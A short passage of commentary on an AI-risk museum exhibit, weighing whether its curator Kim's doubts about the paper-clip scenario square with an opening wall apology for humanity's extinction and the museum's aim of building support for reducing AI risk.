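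Kim's own doubts are the most direct reply to the charge of hype. She called it "highly unlikely" that an AI would turn her into paper clips, which would be an odd claim from someone trying to promote the idea of an all-powerful machine. But she said this in interviews, so visitors who saw the apology on the wall and had not read Mission Local or CNBC may never have learned that the curator doubted the museum's most famous scenario.

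Kim also said that she did not want the museum to dictate an opinion. But according to its website, quoted in blooloop's *AI says 'sorry' for destroying humanity in new exhibition*, the museum hoped to build support for reducing the risks of AI. The two statements are compatible if Kim meant that visitors could decide for themselves how great the danger was, although the museum greeted them with an apology for humanity's extinction.
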